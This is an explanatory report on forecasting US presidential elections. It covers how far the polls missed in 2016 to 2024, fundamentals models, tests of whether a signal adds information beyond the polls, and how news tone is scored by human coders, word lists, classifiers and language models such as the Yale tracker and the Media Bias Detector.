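# News sentiment and language-model probabilities as additions to polls in US presidential races

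## How are presidential races forecast from polls, and how far off have the polls been?

Forecasts of US presidential elections rest mainly on opinion polls. Forecasters average the polls, adjust the average and convert it into a chance of winning for each candidate. Because the polls are sometimes wrong, researchers look for other information to add, and computer analysis of text has made two additions easy to obtain. News sentiment indices measure how favourably the press covers each candidate. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text, will produce a percentage when asked for a candidate's chances. Whether either one improves a forecast depends a good deal on what the polls get wrong and why.

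### What a poll measures

A poll estimates how people would vote if the election were held during the interviews. The pollster draws a sample from voter registration lists, random telephone numbers or online panels and asks whom each person supports. Weighting then makes people from under-represented groups count for more, so that the sample resembles the population in traits such as age, education and race. A likely-voter model estimates who will turn out. This takes guesswork that most surveys can avoid, because there is no census of the people who will vote. The headline figure is the margin, one candidate's lead over the other in percentage points.

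These corrections can shift poll results by several points. Pasek, Mercer and colleagues (2025) collected raw interview files from 24 polling organisations for *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling*, a review for the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the pollsters' professional body. Before any weighting, the interviews overstated the Democratic margin by 8.6 points on average. Weighting them all to common demographics reduced this to 5.5 points, and adding respondents' 2020 votes to the weighting reduced it to 3.4.

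A polling average is a weighted mean of many polls, which forecasters treat as one estimate of where the race stands. The simplest kind counts every recent poll equally. Others give more weight to newer or larger polls and to firms with good records, and subtract each firm's "house effect", its usual lean compared with other firms. These adjustments don't always make the average more accurate. Hillary Clinton won the national vote by 2.1 points in 2016. RealClearPolitics, which used a simple average, had her ahead by 3.2 points; FiveThirtyEight, which used a more complex method, had 3.6; and the Huffington Post had 4.9. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2023) found that none of them beat a plain average of the final national polls. House-effect adjustments also can't remove a lean that every firm shares, because they only compare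 firms with one another.

### From the average to a win probability

Americans elect a president state by state. Each state has a number of electoral votes, and nearly every state gives them all to the candidate who wins there. A candidate needs 270 of the 538 to become president. The winner of the national popular vote lost the Electoral College in 2000 and 2016. A forecasting model therefore needs an estimate for every state, including those that pollsters ignore. In the last two weeks of the 2024 campaign, 15 states and the District of Columbia had no public presidential poll.

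A typical model starts from an expectation for each state, such as the last election's result, and moves it towards the state's polling average. Mongrain and Stegmaier (2024), in *Introduction to Forecasting the 2024 US Elections*, describe a model by Spencer Lindsay and Levi Allen that uses only these two inputs and puts more weight on the polls as Election Day approaches. To get a win probability, forecasters simulate the election thousands of times. Each simulation adds a random national error and a separate random error for each state to the estimates, then counts each candidate's electoral votes. A candidate's win probability is the share of simulations in which they reach 270.

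People often confuse a win probability with an expected share of the vote. Suppose a candidate leads by 2 points in the one state that matters, and the forecaster assumes that errors in the final polling average's margin follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4 points. The candidate then has about a 69% chance of winning. If the forecaster assumes a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance is 84%. The expected vote is roughly 51 to 49 in both cases. A win probability therefore depends heavily on how wrong the forecaster thinks the polls might be, and in 2016 published forecasts of Clinton's chance of winning ranged from 71% to over 99%. Some pollsters, such as the late Andrew Kohut, who said "I'm not a handicapper, I'm a measurer", have chosen not to turn polls into win probabilities.

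Other forecasters rely less on polls of the race, or leave them out, and use fundamentals. These are predictors other than polls of the race and campaign news, chiefly the economy, the president's approval rating and incumbency. Mongrain and Stegmaier conclude from decades of such models that voters mostly judge the government's record, give more weight to the recent direction of the economy than to its level, and become less forgiving once a party has held the White House for two terms.

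The State Presidential Approval/State Economy Model, by Peter Enns, Jonathan Colner, Anusha Kumar and Julius Lagodny, combines presidential approval in each state with state economic conditions, past voting and a bonus for the candidates' home states. Few pollsters measure approval in every state, so the team estimates it from national surveys. They work out how approval varies with age, education, race, sex and place, then apply that pattern to each state's population. In 2024, using data from about 100 days before the election, the model forecast that Kamala Harris would win 49.7% of the two-party vote (the vote for the two main candidates only) and gave Donald Trump a 73% chance of winning the election. The model favored Trump despite the nearly even popular vote because his votes were distributed across states in a way that helped him in the Electoral College.

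A prediction market is an exchange where contracts pay out if an event happens, so their prices can be read as probabilities. The Iowa Electronic Markets, a modern pioneer, also trade contracts whose prices convert into vote shares. Supporters of markets argue that people with money at stake look harder for the truth and that prices respond quickly to news. Academic forecasters began using language models in 2024, when Roberto Cerina and Raymond Duch used them to infer likely votes from people's posts on X, then added up the results as a pollster would.

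### How large the misses have been

Poll error is the actual result minus the final polling average, in points of margin. If the average has the Democrat ahead by 3 and she wins by 1, the error on her margin is minus 2. AAPOR's reviews instead subtract the result from the polls, so a positive number there means that the polls overstated the Democrat's margin. The reviews give two figures, one that keeps the direction of each poll's miss and one that ignores it. In the first, misses on opposite sides cancel, so it shows how far a simple average of the polls leans toward one party. The second shows how far a typical poll was from the result.

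The figures below cover polls from roughly the last two weeks of each campaign. The national figures come from Pasek and colleagues, who recalculated past years on a consistent basis. The battleground figures come from the review of each election: Kennedy and colleagues for 2016; Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues (2022), in *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling*, for 2020; and Pasek and colleagues for 2024. Each review used its own list of battlegrounds (13 states in 2016, seven in 2024), so small differences within the battleground columns mean little.

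| Election | National: lean to the Democrat | National: typical miss | Battlegrounds: lean to the Democrat | Battlegrounds: typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 3.6 |
| 2020 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| 2024 | 2.5 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

The 2016 national polls were good, but polls in a few states were not. Wisconsin's polls showed Clinton ahead by 2 to 12 points and overstated her margin by 6.5 points on average; she lost the state by less than one point. She also lost Michigan and Pennsylvania, where polls had shown her narrowly ahead. Winning all three states would have given her the presidency.

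The 2020 polls had the right winner but a larger error. Clinton and colleagues put the national error at the largest in 40 years, though Joe Biden's lead was big enough that he still won. They also compared the polls' errors with the published margins of error, which cover only random sampling error in one candidate's share. The uncertainty on a lead is up to twice as large. Even allowing for that, 21% of the state polls that published a margin of error missed by more than chance would explain.

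State polls in 2024 had their smallest average error since 1944, but they showed the wrong candidate ahead more often than usual because the race was so close. *So, how did the polls do in 2024?*, a review by the forecasting newsletter Silver Bulletin, reports that only 63% of that year's presidential polls had the eventual winner of the contest ahead, the lowest share since 1998. General-election polls taken in the last three weeks of a campaign have missed by about 5 points on average since 1998, according to a calculation published by Good Morning America. A 2-point error is small by that standard, but it was enough to put the wrong candidate ahead in a race as close as 2024's.

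### Why more polls do not remove the error

Averaging works on errors that differ from poll to poll. Write each poll's error as a part that all the polls share plus a part of its own. If the shared part has variance τ² and each poll's own part has variance σ², the error of an average of *n* polls has variance

τ² + σ²/*n*.

Averaging more polls shrinks their scatter towards zero but does not reduce the lean they share. In the swing states of 2024, poll margins within a state had a standard deviation of about 2.3 points, and there were 190 polls across seven states, or about 27 each. If the polls' own errors were independent, the average in each state would have a scatter of a little over 0.4 of a point (2.3 divided by the square root of 27). The actual lean was 2 points, so nearly all of the error was of the kind that averaging cannot reduce.

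Polling errors are also shared across states. The final polls in 2024 had Harris ahead by a point in Michigan and 0.7 in Wisconsin, level in Pennsylvania, and slightly behind in Arizona, Georgia, Nevada and North Carolina. They overstated her margin in all seven, by between 0.6 points in Georgia and 3.3 in Arizona, and Trump carried all seven. A candidate with an even chance in each of seven states would sweep them once in 128 tries if state errors were independent, and half the time if all seven shared a single error. Actual errors are partly shared, so a sensible simulation draws a national error as well as a separate one for each state.

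Kennedy and colleagues found the best evidence for two causes of the error that polls shared in 2016. First, about 13% of voters in Wisconsin, Florida and Pennsylvania made up their minds in the final week, and they favored Trump by nearly 30 points in Wisconsin and by 17 in the other two states. Polls that had already finished interviewing could not capture these late decisions. Second, graduates answer surveys more readily and leaned toward Clinton that year, but many state pollsters did not weight by education. State polls were about half as likely as national polls to do so, according to an interview published by the Pew Research Center.

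Of the 2020 state polls that disclosed their weighting, 92% adjusted for education, yet the polls were further off than in 2016. Late deciders don't explain the error either, since only about 4% of respondents in the final state polls named neither main candidate, and people who decided in the last week split evenly. Trump voters also did not seem to be lying to interviewers, because the polls overstated Democrats by more in the races for senator and governor, where Trump was not a candidate. That left Clinton and colleagues with nonresponse, meaning that the people who answered differed from those who didn't in ways the weights could not correct. For example, if Republicans who talk to pollsters are less keen on Trump than Republicans who hang up, a sample with the right number of Republicans will still understate his support. This explanation fits the pattern, but nobody can confirm it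 without knowing how the people who didn't respond voted.

By 2024 about three quarters of the firms that answered AAPOR's questionnaire weighted by respondents' past votes at least some of the time. The polls' error shrank but still favored the Democrat. Pasek and colleagues trace it to Republicans in Republican areas, to Hispanic voters, whose support for Harris the polls exaggerated, and to people who voted in 2024 but not in 2020. Most pollsters had also assumed that the electorate would be distributed across the country much as it was in 2020, but turnout rose in counties that had backed Trump and fell in those that had backed Biden.

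Agreement between polls can therefore mislead. The scatter among battleground polls fell from 3.5 points in 2016 to 2.3 in 2024, and some observers suspected herding, which means adjusting results towards those of other polls. Pasek and colleagues tested this by checking whether each firm's polls were closer to the polls released just before them than to those released just after. With one exception, they were not. Firms had instead adopted similar methods, which can produce the same errors.

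Subtracting two or three points from the Democrat is not a reliable correction, because polls don't always lean the same way. National polls understated the Democrat by 3 points in 2012, and adjusting for that error would have made the 2016 forecast worse. Polls also understated the Democrat in 2000, and the midterm polls of 2018 and 2022 hardly leaned either way. Polls have overstated the Democrat in three presidential elections in a row, which is rare, but Trump was on the ballot in all three, and it is unclear whether the lean will outlast his candidacies.

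### What the other forecasts offered in 2024

Fundamentals models and related models gave conflicting forecasts of the 2024 presidential race. Mongrain and Stegmaier collected 12 academic forecasts, eight of which gave an Electoral College count. Of those eight, three favoured Harris and five favoured Trump.

| Model | Main ingredients | Harris, two-party vote | Harris, electoral votes |
|---|---|---|---|
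| Partisan-Bounded Economic | Growth, approval, party identification | 52.4% | 318 |
| Dynamic | Last result, current polls | ahead by 3.8 points | 289 |
| PollyVote | A combination of many forecasts | 50.8% | 276 |
| Long-Range State-Level | Past results, polls, terms in office, home states | 50.7% | 256 |
| PoSSUM | Language models applied to social-media users | 50.4% | 237 |
| State Presidential Approval/State Economy | Approval and economy in each state | 49.7% | 226 |
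| State-by-State Political Economy | State approval, unemployment, past results | none given | 197 |
| Presidential Approval and Party Brands | Approval, standing of the president's party | 47.2% | 168 |
| Actual result | | 49.2% | 226 |

The Enns team's count was exactly right. UC Davis' *PhD alumni Carlos Algara's and Jonathan Colner's models correctly forecast Trump* notes that the team's model and the party-brands model were the only ones in the collection to have Trump winning both the popular vote and the Electoral College. Brad Lockerbie's model of voters' economic pessimism came closest on the popular vote, with 49.1% for Harris against an actual 49.19%, according to East Carolina University's *Dr. Lockerbie's 2024 Presidential Election Forecast*. That closeness is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because the forecasts of Harris's share ranged from 47.2% to the 54.5% implied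 by the Iowa markets, and with so many forecasts across seven points, one was likely to land near the result. The average forecast gave Harris 50.3%, which overstates her margin by about 2.2 points, nearly as much as the national polls did.

The election result equals the final polling average plus the poll error, and forecasters already have the average. An index of news tone or a language model's probability is therefore useful only if it helps predict the error. The test is whether adding it to the polls improves the forecast. Predicting the error is harder than identifying who is ahead. Reporters read polls, and language models are trained on text full of them, so either signal could track the race closely and add nothing to the forecast. An index that rose and fell with Biden's lead in 2020 would not have reduced that year's 3.7-point polling error.

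## What would show that a signal adds information beyond the polls?

A signal adds information beyond the polls only if it improves a forecast that already uses them. This claim is easy to confuse with two less demanding ones. The first is that the signal correlates with results, so that candidates who do better on it tend to get more votes. The second is that it picks the winner.

A signal can track election results closely without adding detectable information to the polls, as betting prices on presidential races show. Erikson and Wlezien (2012), in *Markets vs. polls as election predictors*, compared prices from the last days of past campaigns with polls from the final week. They had both for 12 of the 15 elections from 1952 to 2008. Across those 12, the prices had a correlation of 0.88 with the Democrat's share of the two-party vote (1 would be a perfect match), and the polls had a correlation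 of 0.96. When Erikson and Wlezien put both into one equation, the prices made no detectable contribution.

Counting correct winners is a cruder test. It treats a 51% chance and a 99% chance as the same forecast. Clements and Harvey (2006) point out this loss of information in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*. Counting winners also rewards luck in close races. A signal that had Trump 10 points ahead nationally in 2024 would have picked the winner but missed the margin by more than 8 points, about three times the national polls' error.

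### Testing the signal against the polls

The standard test is a regression, which finds the equation that best fits past results. Each past race supplies a result, a final polling average and a final value of the signal. The equation is

result = *a* + *b* × polling average + *c* × signal + error.

The coefficient *c* is the expected change in the result for a one-unit increase in the signal when the polling average stays the same. The signal doesn't have to be in points of margin, because *c* converts it. If *c* is zero, races with the same polls end the same way on average, whatever the signal. Statisticians then say that the polls "encompass" the signal. In *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998) define encompassing as the case where the best combination of two forecasts puts all the weight on one of them.

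Subtracting the polling average from both sides gives an equation for the poll error:

poll error = *a* + (*b* − 1) × polling average + *c* × signal + error.

The coefficient *c* is the same in both equations, so testing the signal against the result gives the same answer as testing it against the poll error. *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*, a teaching guide from the Economics Network, explains the idea by treating a forecast's error as the information the forecast failed to capture.

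Clements and Harvey show that dropping the polling average from the second equation, to test whether the signal alone predicts the poll error, can give a different answer from the full equation. For presidential races from 1952 to 2008, Erikson and Wlezien estimate that each extra point in a candidate's final poll share went with only 0.74 of an extra point in the vote. Big leads tended to shrink, so the polls predicted part of their own error. A signal that merely copied the polls would predict that part too, and would look informative until the forecaster put the polling average back.

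Erikson and Wlezien had made a related objection in *Are Political Markets Really Superior to Polls as Election Predictors?* (2008). Market prices are forecasts of the Election Day result and polls are not, so comparing prices with raw poll leads favours the markets. When they used the past relationship between polls and results to turn the polls into forecasts, those forecasts were more accurate than the prices more often than not. A fair test of any signal therefore compares it with the best forecast that can be made from the polls alone.

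Their 2012 regression meets that standard. With prices alone in the equation, a rise in the Democrat's price from 50 to 73 cents went with 2.6 more points of vote share. With the polls included, the figure fell to 0.1 of a point, with a standard error of 0.64. With only twelve elections in the data, the true figure could be a point or more in either direction. The regression therefore gives no evidence that prices add information, but it can't rule out a modest amount. It was also a hard test to pass, as Erikson and Wlezien acknowledge, because accurate final polls leave little for anything else to add.

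Extending the data back to 1936 turned the coefficient on prices negative, though not by enough to exclude chance. The longer series includes 1948, when Thomas Dewey's price stood at 89 cents shortly before he lost to Harry Truman. The polls had also favoured Dewey, and the bettors had followed them. Rare large misses like this also cause a problem for the usual significance test, which Harvey and colleagues found becomes unreliable when forecast errors don't follow a bell curve.

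### How much weight a second estimate should get

Suppose the signal is also an estimate of the margin, and neither it nor the polls lean towards one party on average. Let *s*ₚ be the standard deviation of the polls' errors, *s*ₛ that of the signal's errors, and *r* the correlation between the two. A forecaster gives the signal a weight *w* and the polls a weight 1 − *w*. The combined estimate's error then has variance

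(1 − *w*)²*s*ₚ² + *w*²*s*ₛ² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)*r* *s*ₚ*s*ₛ.

The best weight makes this as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to *w* to zero gives

−(1 − *w*)*s*ₚ² + *w* *s*ₛ² + (1 − 2*w*)*r* *s*ₚ*s*ₛ = 0,

and solving for *w* gives

*w* = (*s*ₚ² − *r* *s*ₚ*s*ₛ) / (*s*ₚ² + *s*ₛ² − 2*r* *s*ₚ*s*ₛ).

The lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* work through the same proof. The denominator is the variance of the gap between the two estimates, so it is positive whenever they differ. The numerator is positive only if *r* is less than *s*ₚ/*s*ₛ. A signal less accurate than the polls can therefore improve the forecast if its errors are different enough from theirs.

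This example uses polls with an error spread of 3 points and a signal with a spread of 5. These numbers are realistic, since Erikson and Wlezien's errors for polls and prices since 1952 are about 2.8 and 4.6 when converted from vote share to margin. In the example, the polls show a candidate ahead by 1 point nationally, and the signal shows the same candidate ahead by 4. The table shows the best use of the signal at four values of *r*, assuming errors follow a bell curve.

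| Correlation of errors | Weight on the signal | Spread of the combined error | Combined lead | Chance of winning the popular vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 2.57 | 1.8 | 76% |
| 0.3 | 0.18 | 2.86 | 1.5 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.0 | 63% |
| 0.8 | −0.30 | 2.85 | 0.1 | 51% |

The polls alone imply a 63% chance of winning. Adding a signal that shows a 4-point lead raises the chance to 76% if the signal's errors are independent of the polls', mostly because the expected lead grows from 1 point to 1.8. If the two sets of errors have a correlation of 0.6, adding the signal changes neither the chance nor the expected lead.

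When the correlation between the signal's errors and the polls' errors is 0.8, the signal gets a negative weight. Its errors usually go in the same direction as the polls' errors and are larger, so a signal well above the polls is evidence that both overstate the candidate, and the best estimate is below the polls. *Too similar to combine?* (Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang, 2023) notes that forecasters usually ignore negative weights or set them to zero. Setting them to zero often helps, because when two forecasts are very alike, small changes in the data produce large changes in the estimated weights.

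In the example the error spreads and their correlation are known, but a real forecaster has to estimate them from past races. This is one reason formulas for the best weights often disappoint in practice. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, concludes that simple averages are hard to beat, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) still treats their success as a puzzle. PollyVote, which made one of the 2024 forecasts, grew out of this research. According to *Combining forecasts* (2014), its founders expected large gains from combining polls, markets, experts and models because the methods and data were diverse.

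Equal weights work less well when one source is much weaker. In the example, an equal mix of polls and signal has an error spread of 2.92 if their errors are independent, slightly better than the polls' 3.00. If the correlation between their errors is above about 0.07, the equal mix is worse than the polls alone. A forecaster who doesn't know this correlation for a new signal is safer giving the signal a small weight than an equal one.

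### Signals made partly out of polls

To see why the weight is zero at a correlation of 0.6, suppose an index is the polling average plus random noise with a spread of 4 points. The polls' errors have a spread of 3 points, so the index's errors have a spread of √(3² + 4²) = 5 points. Their correlation with the polls' errors is 3/5, or 0.6. The formula correctly gives this index no weight, because the index adds no information to the polls.

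A real signal may partly repeat the polls and partly add something new. If it is half polling average and half independent information, and its error spread is still 5 points, its errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the polls' errors. The best weight on the signal is then 0.18, and adding it to the polls reduces the error spread only from 3 points to 2.86.

News coverage can repeat the polls' errors. Erikson and Wlezien describe modern campaign news as dominated by stories about who is ahead in the polls. A story about a struggling campaign may be negative because a poll was bad for the candidate. If the poll was wrong, the story's tone is wrong in the same direction, and a tone index built from many such stories takes on the polls' error. How closely tone follows the polls in practice has to be measured.

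A language model can pick up other people's forecasts from its training text or from articles it retrieves before answering. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) calls this piggybacking and warns that it can make claims of human-level forecasting circular. Some tests put a forecast in the prompt itself. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells human forecasts, cites a finding that one model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices in its prompts. Such answers would score about as well as the prices and add almost nothing to them.

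A signal can also share the polls' errors without copying them. If the people who avoid pollsters also post less about politics online, a signal built from online posts could overstate support for the same candidate as the polls.

### Scoring probabilities with and without the signal

Some signals are probabilities rather than margins, so forecasters need a way to score probabilities. The Brier score is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The log score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better on both. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the log score.

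If the candidate in the example wins, raising the forecast from 63% to 76% improves the Brier score from 0.14 to 0.06 and the log score from 0.46 to 0.27. If the candidate loses, the same change worsens the Brier score from 0.40 to 0.58 and the log score from 0.99 to 1.43. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. A forecaster who gives 99% to the loser gets 4.6 on the log score, while the Brier score cannot exceed 1.

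Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they actually believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) sets out the general theory. For the Brier score, if the true chance is *p* and the forecaster states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The forecaster can change only the second term, which is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If the candidate's true chance is 76%, stating 63% adds 0.13², or about 0.017, to the expected score. The outcome of a single race shifts the comparison by several times that amount, so one race cannot show whether the signal helped.

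Forecasts must also be scored on races that were not used to fit the equation. Adding a column of random numbers to a regression never makes it fit its own data worse, and usually makes it fit slightly better. On new races the random column makes forecasts worse on average, because its estimated coefficient won't be exactly zero. Clark and West (2005) show in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models* that a model with a useless extra predictor should therefore have a larger average error than the simpler model, and they offer a correction for this. When races are scarce, forecasters can fit the equation on all but one, forecast that one, and repeat until they have forecast every race.

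Three studies outside presidential politics show why a signal's own accuracy isn't enough to tell whether it adds information. Dudley and Magdaleno (2026), in *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting*, combined market prices with an ensemble of expert models on 16 weekly questions about flu hospitalisations. The markets were less accurate than the ensemble, and the combination scored best with zero weight on the markets under both the Brier and the log score. They chose that weight using the same 16 questions they scored it on, which should have helped the markets if they had anything to add.

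*AIA Forecaster* (2025) reports that a forecasting system built from language models was less accurate than market prices on a set of heavily traded markets, with a Brier score of 0.126 against 0.111. A mix of about one-third system and two-thirds market scored 0.106 on questions left out of the fitting.

In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) call the gain from using the model instead of the existing forecast "replacement advantage" and the gain from using both "combination value". For the Brier score, they show that combination value depends on whether the model's disagreements with the existing forecast correlate with that forecast's errors, so even large disagreements add no value if they are unrelated to the errors.

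The researchers tested this on 4,974 questions with existing forecasts from markets, crowds and statistical models. The best language model's Brier score was 25% worse than that of the existing forecasts, but combining the forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. The researchers had first corrected the existing forecasts for systematic over- or underconfidence, so the gain did not come from that correction. A later set of 1,173 questions showed a similar gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no gain.

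Two of their other results suggest that it is hard to add information in presidential races. Showing the language models the existing forecast cut their combination value by about half, from 0.00153 to 0.00072. The models also got less weight on questions where more people were trading or forecasting, falling from about 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most. Presidential elections attract very heavy trading and polling.

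When a test gives language models an existing forecast, their scores should be compared with the score for repeating that forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) calculates this score for ForecastBench, an ongoing contest for AI forecasters that includes questions from prediction markets. On the contest's 100-point index, where always saying 50% scores 50 and higher is better, ForecastBench's own baseline models scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, better than the models did even when they had the price. For an election, the equivalent comparison is the score of the polling average's win probability.

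Regression coefficients are a poor way to rank signals that overlap heavily. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), by a developer of forecasting systems, split ForecastBench questions into random halves and ranked the models on each. The rankings by Brier score agreed closely (reliability 0.87), but the rankings by coefficient barely agreed (0.22). When a model's forecasts are nearly the same as the market price, a regression can divide the weight between them almost arbitrarily. The preprint instead measures how much the fit improves when the model's forecast is added to the price. It pools thousands of forecasts because this measure is also noisy for any one model.

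### Causes and early warnings

A signal can predict results without influencing them. Erikson and Wlezien note that betting prices do not cause votes. Similarly, if coverage turned negative because reporters had noticed a campaign's weak organisation, its tone could predict a loss without changing anyone's mind. Coverage could also persuade many voters and still add nothing to the forecast, because the polling average would already include their new preferences. A forecaster only needs the relationship between signal and result to hold in the next election, though that is harder to judge without knowing what produces it.

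A signal may also give earlier notice of a change in the polls without improving the final forecast. To test for earlier notice, a researcher checks whether today's signal predicts the change in the polling average over the next week, with today's average held constant. To test for a better final forecast, the researcher checks whether the signal improves a prediction of the election result based on the last polling average. A signal could lead the polls by a week throughout September and October but add nothing on election eve, because the polls would have caught up.

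Weather forecasting offers an example of early notice. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, compared prices on the Kalshi exchange with public forecasts for seven US cities. After the first hour of trading, the market's implied forecast had about 10% less error than the best single public forecast. From one update to the next, that public forecast moved four times as far towards the market as the market moved towards it, so prices reflected information before the public forecast did.

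A signal that detects changes in opinion before polls do can improve the final forecast of an election when those changes come too late for polls to record. Detecting late deciders' move towards Trump early in 2016 could have helped predict that year's poll error. There was no such move to detect in 2020.

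## How is the tone of news coverage turned into a number?

The tone of coverage is how favourable it is to a candidate. To measure it, researchers choose news outlets, divide their output into units such as headlines, sentences or whole articles, and label each unit positive, negative or neutral towards the candidate. The usual summary is net tone, the percentage of positive units minus the percentage of negative ones. If 30% of the stories about a candidate are positive and 45% are negative, net tone is −15. At first people did the labelling, and researchers later automated it with word lists, trained classifiers and language models.

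### Human coders

Media Tenor, a firm that collects and codes news content, supplied the data for a series of reports on the 2016 race from Harvard's Shorenstein Center. According to *News Coverage of the 2016 Presidential Primaries* (Patterson, 2016), Media Tenor's trained staff record every statement about a candidate that runs to more than five lines in print or five seconds on television. They note the topics and rate the tone on a six-point scale. The firm then combines the ratings to classify each story as positive, negative or without clear tone for each candidate, so the same story can be positive for one and negative for another.

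Human coders can usually tell whom a criticism is aimed at, and they can recognise sarcasm, but they are slow and expensive, which limits how much news a project can cover. Patterson's report, for example, drew on eight outlets.

### Word lists

The simplest automatic method needs only a list of positive words and a list of negative ones. Software counts how many words in a text are on each list, subtracts the negative count from the positive count and divides by the length of the text. One widely used set of lists is Lexicoder, which Lori Young and Stuart Soroka designed for political texts.

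GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language and Tone, scores news from more than 60,000 sources in a similar way. Its tone score is

tone = 100 × (positive words − negative words) / all words.

A 130-word article with two more negative words than positive ones scores about −1.5. Scores can in theory range from −100 to +100, but most articles fall between −10 and +10, according to the ONS, the UK's statistics office.

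GDELT has not released the software that calculates the score. Klimin (2026), in *Agreement Between Reconstructed and Native GDELT GKG Records*, tried to rebuild it, using a separate set of articles to adjust the word lists so that the results matched GDELT's scores as closely as possible. On 193,550 English articles, the rebuilt score differed from GDELT's by an average of 1.79 points, which is a lot when most articles score within 10 points of zero. Some of the gap may come from differences between the text Klimin retrieved and the text GDELT originally processed. For articles whose titles and lengths matched, the average difference fell to 1.47 points.

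Word lists also ignore context. *Macroeconomic forecasting through news, emotions and narrative* (2020) points out that a general-purpose Harvard dictionary treats "tax" and "cost" as negative. Campaign coverage often uses these words, so a story about a candidate's popular tax cut could get a more negative score just because it mentions tax.

Averaging over many articles removes some of this error. The GDELT Project's *GEG* compared seven word-list scores with a neural network's sentiment scores across 69 million articles. Depending on the list, the correlation ranged from 0.27 to 0.5 for single articles and from 0.24 to 0.82 for daily averages, so averaging raised the highest correlation but not the lowest. As with polls, averaging cannot remove an error that all the articles share. Another limitation is that the word lists and the neural network both scored each article as a whole rather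 than its treatment of any one person.

### Why sentiment is not stance

Sentiment is the positive or negative feeling of a text as a whole, while stance is the position a text takes towards a named candidate. Burnham (2024), in *Stance detection*, defines detecting stance as identifying the beliefs a document expresses, and notes that researchers often use sentiment analysis for it even though the two are distinct.

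Yale's *Presidential Coverage Tracker*, a project that measures how the news covers the president, illustrates the difference with the headlines "Biden struggles to contain inflation" and "Inflation eases under Biden". Suppose a word list counts "struggles" and "inflation" as negative and contains none of the other words. By GDELT's formula, the first headline scores −40 (two negative words out of five) and the second −25 (one out of four), even though the second is good news for Biden.

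*Road to the White House* (2020) measured the sentiment of articles that mentioned candidates during the 2020 primaries. Articles mentioning Donald Trump were more negative in conservative outlets than in others, although the conservative outlets supported him. This was probably because many of those articles attacked his opponents. An index that counted negative sentiment as hostility to Trump would have wrongly rated the conservative outlets as more hostile to him than the others.

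### Trained classifiers and the Yale tracker

A classifier is a program that learns to label texts from labelled examples. *Analyzing Mass Media influence using natural language processing and time series analysis* (2019) applied one to coverage of the 2016 race. It took sentences that mentioned Hillary Clinton or Trump, labelled each mention positive, negative or neutral, and calculated how much more favourable each outlet was to Clinton than to Trump. Every outlet was more favourable to Clinton, but the difference was significantly smaller for Fox News. Labelling sentences rather than whole articles ties the label more closely to the candidate, but a sentence can be negative without criticising the person it names.

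Newer classifiers address this by estimating whether a short statement about the candidate, such as "Biden is performing well", is true given the document. The user writes the statement, so the same model can handle many tasks. Burnham, Kahn and colleagues (2024), in *Political DEBATE*, trained two such models for political text. The training data paired about 200,000 political documents with 852 statements. Burnham and colleagues kept a document only if its original label agreed with one from a much larger language model. This removed many mistakes, but it probably also removed ambiguous texts, which are the hardest to label.

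Anyone can keep a copy of these models and run it on an ordinary computer, which lets researchers use the same model from one election to the next. Companies do not archive old versions of their commercial language models for researchers, so an index built with one in 2024 might be impossible to extend to 2028 with that version.

The Yale tracker uses Political DEBATE with some extra training. It works in four steps:

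1. It collects closed-caption transcripts from six television networks and headlines from 11 digital news outlets.
2. It splits each transcript into windows of three sentences and keeps the windows that mention "Trump". For digital news, the unit is the headline.
3. The model tests two statements on each unit, one that the author believes Trump is performing well and one that the author believes he is performing poorly. A "yes" to the first makes the unit positive, and a "yes" to the second makes it negative.
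4. Each week's net score is the percentage of positive units minus the percentage of negative ones.

Three sentences usually give the model enough context to identify what a remark is about. However, the name filter makes the tracker skip any window that refers to Trump only as "the president".

The tracker's charts also show a smoothed line, in which each point is calculated from the nearest half of the weeks in the data. Points in the middle of the line therefore use data from later weeks as well as earlier ones. A researcher testing whether tone predicted past polls should use the raw weekly values, because the smoothed line includes information that nobody had at the time.

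The tracker's data begin in January 2025, so it has not yet covered a presidential general election. *Reading Between the Headlines* uses a language-model measure of newspaper headlines that goes back to 1980.

### Language models as coders

A large language model can label news by following written instructions, with no training examples. The Media Bias Detector, run by researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, does this for 21 news publishers (Haider, Tohidi and colleagues, 2026, *The Media Bias Detector*). Software captures each publisher's homepage five times a day and ranks the articles by position, headline size and images. The language model GPT-4o then labels the 20 most prominent, writing a short analysis of each article and scoring it from −5 to +5 for tone and, separately, for political lean. Negative lean scores mean the article favours Democrats, and positive ones mean it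 favours Republicans.

The scores were stable across five runs of the same instructions on 50 articles, with an average correlation of 0.99 for lean and 0.97 for tone. However, neither score measures how favourable an article is to a candidate. The tone score measures the sentiment of the whole article. The lean score can reflect an article's subject, and GPT-4o tends to rate articles that support social justice movements as Democratic-leaning even when they neither endorse nor criticise either party. An index of how favourable coverage is to each candidate would need a further question about that candidate.

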